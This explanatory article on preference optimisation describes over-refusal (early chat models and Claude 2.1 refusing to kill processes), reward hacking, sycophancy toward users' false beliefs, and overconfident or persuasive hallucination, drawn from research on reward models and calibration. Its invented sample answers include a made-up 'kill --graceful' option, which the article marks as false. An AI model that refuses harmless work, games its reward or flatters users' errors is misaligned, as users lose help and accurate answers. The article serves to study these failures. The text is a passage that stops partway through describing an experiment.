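# Side effects of preference optimisation: false certainty, persuasive hallucination, verbosity and over-refusal

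## How does preference optimisation work, and what are its four side effects?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person or another AI model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became standard after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and it made language models far easier to use. Researchers have also linked this training to four side effects: models can sound more certain than they should, defend wrong answers convincingly, write too much, and refuse harmless requests.

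Suppose a programmer asks, "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" On Linux or a Mac, a good answer takes three lines. The programmer finds the process's number with the command `pgrep`, types `kill` followed by that number, and, if nothing happens, types `kill -9` and the number, which tells the operating system to end the process even if it ignores the ordinary kill signal.

These invented answers show how each side effect can spoil a reply to a user who asks how to kill a Python process. An answer with false certainty might say: "Type kill -9 and the number. This works instantly, every time." The command is correct, but it doesn't always work instantly, since a process stuck waiting for a disk can survive even kill -9 until the wait ends. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, and apparent evidence makes it persuasive: "Use kill --graceful.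 Python 3.9 added support for it, so the interpreter saves your variables before it exits, as the release notes explain." Neither the option nor the release note exists. A verbose answer may be entirely true, but it praises the question, explains what a process is and tabulates nine signals before giving the command in the sixth paragraph, then offers to write a monitoring script. An over-refusal mistakes the harmless request for a violent one and replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing."

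Over-refusal has occurred in real chat models. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a reply from an early chat model that declined to explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, refused a request to kill all the Python processes on a server. Lambert warns against blaming the training alone for either reply. The system prompt, a set of instructions an operator places before the conversation, also shapes what a model refuses, and many chat products run separate filters that intercept a request before the main model receives it. The same caution applies to the other three side effects, because a finished chatbot is the product of several stages, any of which can affect its behaviour.

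### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to mention an executive order, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge, but the model also picks up errors in the text and the tones people use when writing about things they don't understand.

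Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of questions paired with good answers, so the model learns to answer. InstructGPT's developers used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million, most of them written by other models. If the example answers are long, or refuse anything that mentions killing, the model will tend to copy that even before anyone has compared two answers.

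Then the developers collect preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. The record shows which answer won but not why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a plain comparison may also hide how strong the preference was. Two raters may leave identical records after choosing the long answer about the Python process, one because only that answer has the right command and the other because it looks thorough.

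A reward model turns these records into a score that a computer can apply to any answer. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, r. The standard way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. The fitting also doesn't distinguish qualities that should earn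 points from those that merely correlate with winning.

The last stage optimises the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often PPO) adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the score applies to the whole answer, training on a reply that scores well for its first line also makes its needless last paragraph more probable.

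Left to itself, this process would chase the score wherever it led. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it go. For any fixed reward there is an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

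π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this solution. Developers also usually revise the preference data, the reward model and the safety policies and then train again, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF as more a continuing process than a single algorithm. The formula is still the clearest way to see what the last stage does to a model's habits.

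### From a mild preference to a dominant habit

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers to a question sound confident and 70% sound hedged. The answers are otherwise equal, but a confident tone earns one extra point of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point advantage means that raters pick the confident answer 73% of the time.

If β is 0.5, the solution multiplies the probability of each confident answer by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4, relative to the hedged ones. The odds of a confident answer rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 3.17, so the share of confident answers rises from 30% to about 76%.

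The penalty keeps the share from reaching 100%. At 76%, the average reward from confidence is 0.76 and the KL divergence is about 0.45, so the objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or roughly 0.54. A model that was always confident would earn an average reward of 1, but its divergence of 1.2 would reduce the objective to 0.40. The share depends heavily on β, reaching only 54% at β = 1 but 96% at β = 0.25. The scale of the reward matters in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can therefore produce policies that behave quite differently.

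Real rewards are messier than one point for tone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general version. Take any trait of an answer. At the exact solution, its average level changes by

Cov(trait, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance runs over answers from the starting model. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) In plain words, optimisation increases any trait that is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, with the highest rewards counting for most. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. Here p is the trait's starting share, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers that have it, and m₀ is the same average among answers that lack it. The confidence example gives 0.30 × 0.70 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92, or 0.46, which is the climb from 30% to 76%.

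The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always shows the trait. This kind of optimisation reweights outputs the starting model can already produce, so a habit that seems to come from preference training partly originates in earlier stages. A trait can also become more common without being what the judges reward. If confident answers are correct more often, rewarding correctness alone will make confident answers more common, which is not a fault. An increase counts as a side effect only if the trait grows more than the quality that came with it.

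A developer who compares only mean rewards can also wrongly predict which answers training will make more common. Under weak optimisation, the group with the higher mean becomes more common, but under strong optimisation the highest rewards matter most. In a hypothetical case, answers that cite an official-looking source usually score 0, but one in a hundred scores 5, while all other answers score 0.2. With weak optimisation (β = 5), training makes the citing answers slightly rarer because their mean score is lower. When optimisation is stronger (β = 0.5), the rare high scores outweigh everything else, and nearly every answer cites a source.

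Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected answers by reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as predicted. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment supports the theory's prediction of whether a habit grows or shrinks, but it doesn't show how large the net effect will be in a deployed model, because real training only approximates the exact solution and users ask a different mix of questions.

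### Three variations

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and its starting point:

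−log σ( β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] )

Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. This is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less compute, but it has the same objective, and any bias in the recorded choices passes directly into the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods can also be over-optimised, with quality, as judged by GPT-4, following the same kind of curve against KL divergence as in RLHF. Correcting for length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

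Best-of-N changes no parameters. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. If the reward model always ranks a confident answer above a hedged one, and 30% of answers are confident, best-of-4 delivers a hedged answer only when all four are hedged, which has probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The confident share is therefore again 76%. At N = 16 it is above 99%. The distance from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.64 for N = 4 and only 10 for N = 60,000. Because the method is simple, researchers often use it to study a reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning.

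Training on verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a known solution to a mathematics problem. This kind of training produced the "reasoning" models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and it takes up a growing share of the computing power that developers use after pretraining. Lambert reports that many developers drop the KL penalty for this training, partly because a check is harder to exploit than a learned score. A check that looks only at whether the process died would give the boastful and the careful answer the same mark, so it would not directly favour either tone. It would also give full marks to a correct command with a made-up explanation. DeepSeek R1's final stage mixed verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models, so a habit in such a model could come from either.

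### When the score and the goal part ways

All these methods raise a score that is only a proxy for the real goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which is what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which is what training measures. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. The model doesn't need to intend this, because the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever earned them the score. Reward hacking also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A verbose model may score highly even on prompts it has never seen, because the flaw is in what the score measures.

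*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the classic measurement of this effect. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised a policy against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-N followed d(a − b·d), with a and b depending on the size of the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimisation lowers the gold score. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. A KL penalty helped no more than early stopping, though Gao and colleagues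 cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Until recently, it was unclear how much optimisation a given amount of preference data could support. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit and tests it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Increasing K beyond about log M therefore adds no true reward and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score rose roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only about 40%.

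Both experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they measure how far the learned reward model's scores differ from those of the judge it imitates. More data narrows that gap, even if slowly. But the judge's choices can also differ from the actual quality of the answers. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons in their proofs, and the amplification remains. If raters pick the assured answer about the Python process because it sounds assured, collecting more of their ratings will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

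## What do raters and reward models reward besides correctness?

Judges sometimes pick the worse of two answers out of ignorance. Someone new to Linux may choose an answer with an invented `kill --graceful` option because they believe the option exists. But even a judge who knows every command may consistently prefer a numbered list when both answers give the same command. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a judging error and the second a judging bias, which it defines as a systematic change in the verdict when something irrelevant to the task changes and the quality of the answers stays fixed. A bias doesn't cancel out over thousands of comparisons, as scattered errors partly do.

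A bias can start with the rater, appear as an imbalance in the recorded choices, and grow when developers fit a reward model to those choices. Researchers have measured each step, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and prompts.

### Raters overlook errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowdworkers news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions written by chat models of the time. One group marked each answer for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did. This may be partly because raters can see a refusal at a glance but have to look up a fact. The crowdworkers' agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals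 and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then varied the tone by putting a hidden instruction before the prompt to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Since the instruction might also change how many mistakes the model made, they checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

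| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers complained about them least, even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They flagged errors in about a tenth as many assertive answers as the researchers did, compared with a fifth as many ordinary answers and more than half as many cautious ones.

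The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They also checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The difference in the errors crowdworkers missed is much larger. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This could be because raters reward an assured tone or because good answers tend to sound assured. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the comparison trained with on-policy RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

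Sycophancy can also begin with raters. Shapira and colleagues use the word narrowly, for agreement with a user's false belief, and exclude mistakes the model would have made anyway. Others include flattery and unearned praise too. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. To explain this, they suggest that a rater may favour the answer that feels kinder to the user or may share the user's misconception. One conjecture is that people who rate answers to their own questions will produce more sycophantic reward models than people who rate answers to someone else's, if shared misconceptions matter much.

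### AI judges have preferences of their own

Much preference data has no human rater. GPT-4, for instance, judged the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how formatting affects such a judge by pairing answers that contained one kind of formatting with copies that lacked it. A judge indifferent to formatting would pick the formatted version 50% of the time. In 200 comparisons for each kind, GPT-4 Turbo picked it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 87% for links and 87% for emojis.

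In human votes, winning answers also tended to contain more bold text and lists, but Zhang and colleagues found no preference for emojis or links. These votes are weaker evidence of bias because they compare different answers rather than the same answer with and without formatting. UltraFeedback was less skewed than the other collections, perhaps because its instructions had GPT-4 score truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were combined.

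Newer judges differ in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler but still preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, which is roughly what a developer would want. Some judges also favour their own answers. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model's answers on the MindEval benchmark below the judging panel's average, but scored its own 0.41 points above that average.

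*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting also sway both human raters and AI judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every AI judge it tested penalised hedged answers. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge therefore gets different biases, some of them stronger, and they vary with the judge model.

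### From recorded choices to a reward model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with reward models' scores on the same answers. It tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy in the broad sense, and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions, and the answers in each pair differed mainly in that feature.

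To test a feature such as jargon, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an existing answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting also changes a text in other ways. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

The tested models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. A high figure can reflect what people also prefer, as it did with lists, where the four reward models in the experiment disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, and the average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

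Overall rates can mislead, as the sycophancy results show. The reward models chose the flattering version no more often than people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of the individual pairs. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in the preference data on which all four had been trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The reward models favoured jargon far more strongly than people did. Across the five features, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the test pairs and +0.36 with the reward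 models' choices.

The experiment covers only single English questions, and its standard is the majority vote of three people, who may overlook errors, as Hosking's crowdworkers did. An imbalance in the data also does not prove that the data caused the bias, which could have come from associations already in the language model on which the reward model was built.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether biased preference data causes a reward model to favour formatting. They removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version of an answer above an otherwise identical version 51% of the time, and the bold version 57.5%. Then they added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat its own unformatted copy. When these made up 0.14% of the data, lists won 71.5% of the test comparisons, and at 0.7%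 they won 77.5%. The win rate for bold text rose more slowly at first, to 66% at a share of 0.35%, but reached 88% at 0.7%. The starting data held at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why so few planted pairs are enough. It attributes each win to a difference in score. If two answers have the same content, only the formatting can account for that difference, so every planted pair raises the reward for formatting. The researchers had removed the other formatted answers, so no other pairs counteract this. In ordinary preference data, 500 wins for formatted answers would carry a weaker signal, since many of those answers would also have better content. The result shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but it doesn't establish 0.7% as a general threshold.

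The bias also carried over to Llama 3 8B when Zhang and colleagues trained it with DPO, using these reward models to choose the preferred answers. The model already used bold text and lists frequently, and after training it used them more often. Even the reward model trained without formatted examples had this effect. In a separate comparison, methods that keep collecting new answers from the policy during training, such as PPO, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

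Even when raters prefer answers with some feature in most comparisons, the reward model may not reward that feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in average reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than the average win rate p. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user's false belief is compared with ten answers that correct it. It beats nine of them 60% of the time (log-odds of about 0.41 each) and the tenth, an excellent correction, only 1% of the time (log-odds of −4.6). The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the corrections earn a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result for a reward model that fits the population's preferences exactly. Because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins, it helps to include excellent answers among those that raters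 compare.

### An audit of five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such biases persist in good public reward models. Of the five models tested, three came from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and these four ranked near the top of a standard leaderboard. The fifth, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Most tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see when an irrelevant feature made a model score a wrong answer above a right one.

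The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each reward model scored a correct maths solution above a wrong one when the correct solution was concise and when it was padded. The next column gives the percentage-point fall in accuracy when the correct answer opened with a hedge. The last gives the share of questions on which the reward model favoured a user's wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Concise and correct | Padded and correct | Loss from hedging | Sided with wrong user |
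|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a language model solve school maths problems many times. For each problem, they kept a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180, then had the model pad the correct one to around 480. Padding shouldn't affect which solution a reward model prefers. DeBERTa did no better than chance when both solutions were of ordinary length, but picked the correct one much more often once it was padded, which is the classic length bias. The four newer models showed the opposite bias, often preferring a wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated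 the training data to remove the preference for length, and the researchers conclude that this can overcorrect.

On a broader set of prompts, the newer reward models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations don't control for quality, so some of the extra reward may have been for better content. The length penalty applies to padded maths solutions and may not apply to other kinds of long answer.

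In the hedging test, the researchers added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged. When both answers were wrong, the unhedged one scored higher more often in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and data set, although the hedged one ought to score higher because it is less misleading. On maths questions, the Skywork model based on Llama scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time.

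The test measured sycophancy in the narrow sense. The researchers added a line to each question in which the user suggested an answer, and they kept only the questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without that line. The reward models still favoured the mistaken user's answer on 24% to 63% of these questions, which is hard to explain by an inability to identify the correct answer.

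Fein and colleagues tested the effect of answer position by moving the correct option through places A to D in multiple-choice questions. On maths questions, the reward models' accuracy varied across the four places with a standard deviation of 8 to 28 percentage points. On MMLU, a test of broad academic knowledge, the three Skywork models varied by 2 points or less. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. Reward models seldom score multiple-choice questions in practice, so this result probably matters less for chatbots than the others.

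The evidence on writing style is the weakest. To estimate how closely each of 4,800 answers matched a language model's style, the researchers measured how much more probable the answer was under that model than under a panel of others. Rewards correlated with this measure at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. The answers weren't matched for content, so a reward model may have been responding to quality that happened to go with a style. Sycophancy and style biases were also harder to remove than the others, which responded to a simple edit of the reward model's internal representations.

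### When the preference makes sense

Raters often have good reason to like detail, clear structure or a confident tone. A detailed answer may include a step that a short one leaves out, and people usually sound more certain about things they know. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models rely on such features because each carries some information about quality. In Hosking's data, for example, the researchers found factual errors in 25% of the answers written in simple language and 19% of those written in complex language.

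Weakening a reward model's preference for longer answers can make it less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Bu and others in which two methods of doing this lowered the model's overall accuracy. Its failure rate more than doubled on questions where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

Optimisation can destroy the link between confidence and correctness that made it sensible to prefer confident answers. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are hedged and are right 50% of the time. A rater who can't check the facts sees one of each. If exactly one of them is right, it is the confident one four times out of five, so the rater is sensible to choose it, and a reward model fitted to such choices will learn to reward confidence. The policy can then earn more reward by getting more answers right or by deleting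 "I think", which is much easier. If training makes every answer sound confident and changes nothing else, confident answers will be right only 65% of the time, and their tone will no longer help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

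## Why do trained models sound more certain than they should?

A chatbot's confidence can appear in its token probabilities, in the confidence it states, and in its tone. Suppose a user asks which signal a plain `kill` command sends to a Python process. Before the model writes "SIGTERM", it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, perhaps 85% to this one. Users seldom see these token probabilities. If the user asks how sure the model is, it may write "95%", which is called verbalised confidence. The answer's tone also conveys a level of confidence, as in "It's definitely SIGTERM", "I think it's SIGTERM", or just "SIGTERM". The model generates the percentage and the word "definitely" like any other text, and nothing guarantees that they will match the 85%. Preference optimisation could distort all three, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

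### How to measure overconfidence

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with different levels of confidence. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

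ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 64 right, the gap in that bin is 4 points and the ECE over all 200 answers is 12 points.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not be useful. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its users can't tell from the scores which answers to check. Many researchers therefore also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is no better than guessing).

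ECE can also fall without any drop in the model's confidence. If a model gives 100% confidence for every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so improving its accuracy from 70% to 80% cuts its ECE from 30 points to 20. More generally, when a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE; otherwise, that sum is an upper limit. This relationship helps in comparing training methods, since most of them also change accuracy.

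### Post-training distorts token probabilities

Pretrained models usually have well-calibrated token probabilities. The best-known early observation comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which found that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after post-training (the stages that follow pretraining). Comparing the model only before and after post-training can't show which stage made its calibration worse.

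*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer open models and isolated one possible cause, the chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to compare the probability a model gave each option with how often options given that probability were correct. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

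| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points and the template another 2.7, about a sixth of the total. Post-training alone added between 2 points for the larger Llama model and 32 for the smaller Gemma, so the developer's recipe or the model's size must matter a great deal. But the experiment treats supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation as a single step. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and others identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main drivers of miscalibration, which would mean that much of it comes from the earlier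 stage, supervised fine-tuning.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared Mistral 7B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after subsequent DPO. They measured how well the probability of an answer, counting different wordings of it together, matched its accuracy. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence that preference optimisation itself distorts probabilities, though it comes from one small model family and one training method.

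Their explanation concerns the training objective, and it applies even if the raters have no bias at all. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If 70% of comparable texts continue with answer A and 30% with answer B, the average loss is

−0.7 log p(A) − 0.3 log(1 − p(A))

and it is lowest when p(A) is exactly 0.7. A model therefore does best under this loss by matching the real frequencies.

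Maximising a reward gives a model no incentive to match its probabilities to its chance of being right. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and a reward model scores each answer by its true chance of being right, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of A by exp((0.7 − 0.3)/β). With β = 0.2, the odds rise from 2.3 to about 17, and the probability of A rises from 70% to 95%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Training has made the model choose the better answer more consistently, as the developers wanted, but the model's probability no longer measures its chance of being right.

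Distorted probabilities can still contain useful information. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. After statistical correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8 points on every benchmark in the study. A developer with access to the probabilities can often correct them this way, but a user who sees only the chat can't.

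### Training without preferences leaves models overconfident too

Training on verifiable rewards should avoid overconfidence if biased preferences were its only cause. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026), a study from Amazon's cloud division, tested such training on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered commonsense and science questions and classified prompts as safe or unsafe. One version of each model learned by supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels, and another by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Correct answers scored 1 and all others scored 0.

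The models were already extremely overconfident before this training, although according to the abstract the training "produces extremely overconfident models". Averaged over the three models and four data sets, GRPO raised accuracy from 80.1% to 86.0% and reduced the ECE from 18.2 points to 13.3. Adding accuracy to ECE gives an average confidence of about 98% before training and 99% after. The ECE fell because the models gave more right answers, as the researchers acknowledge. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 83.2% but reduced the ECE to 6.3 points.

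To find out why GRPO left the overconfidence in place, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the starting models. In 95% to almost 100% of the samples, depending on the model and task, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no low-confidence answers to reinforce.

The models gave extreme probabilities because they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same data set that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave it a probability near 1. By the time a model reaches the answer token, the reasoning has already determined the answer, so the probability reflects only that the answer follows from the reasoning, not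 any doubt about the reasoning itself. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise predict that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, even in a base model.

Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the training loss. When an answer is wrong, the term pushes the final token's probabilities towards an even split among the options. The average ECE fell to 8.5 points with no loss of accuracy. Their supervised fine-tuning did well for a similar reason, since it applied the −log p loss directly to a one-token answer. One-token answers are a favourable case, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning on long, assured chat answers would also improve calibration.

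### Reward models favour high stated confidence

When models state their confidence as a number, the number is usually high. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. The models' accuracy varied considerably, but most of the confidence figures they gave were above 90%.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in reward models. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer of each pair is the better one. They made two copies of each answer, then added a line stating a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. They also put an instruction before the question asking for such a score, so that the added line would make sense.

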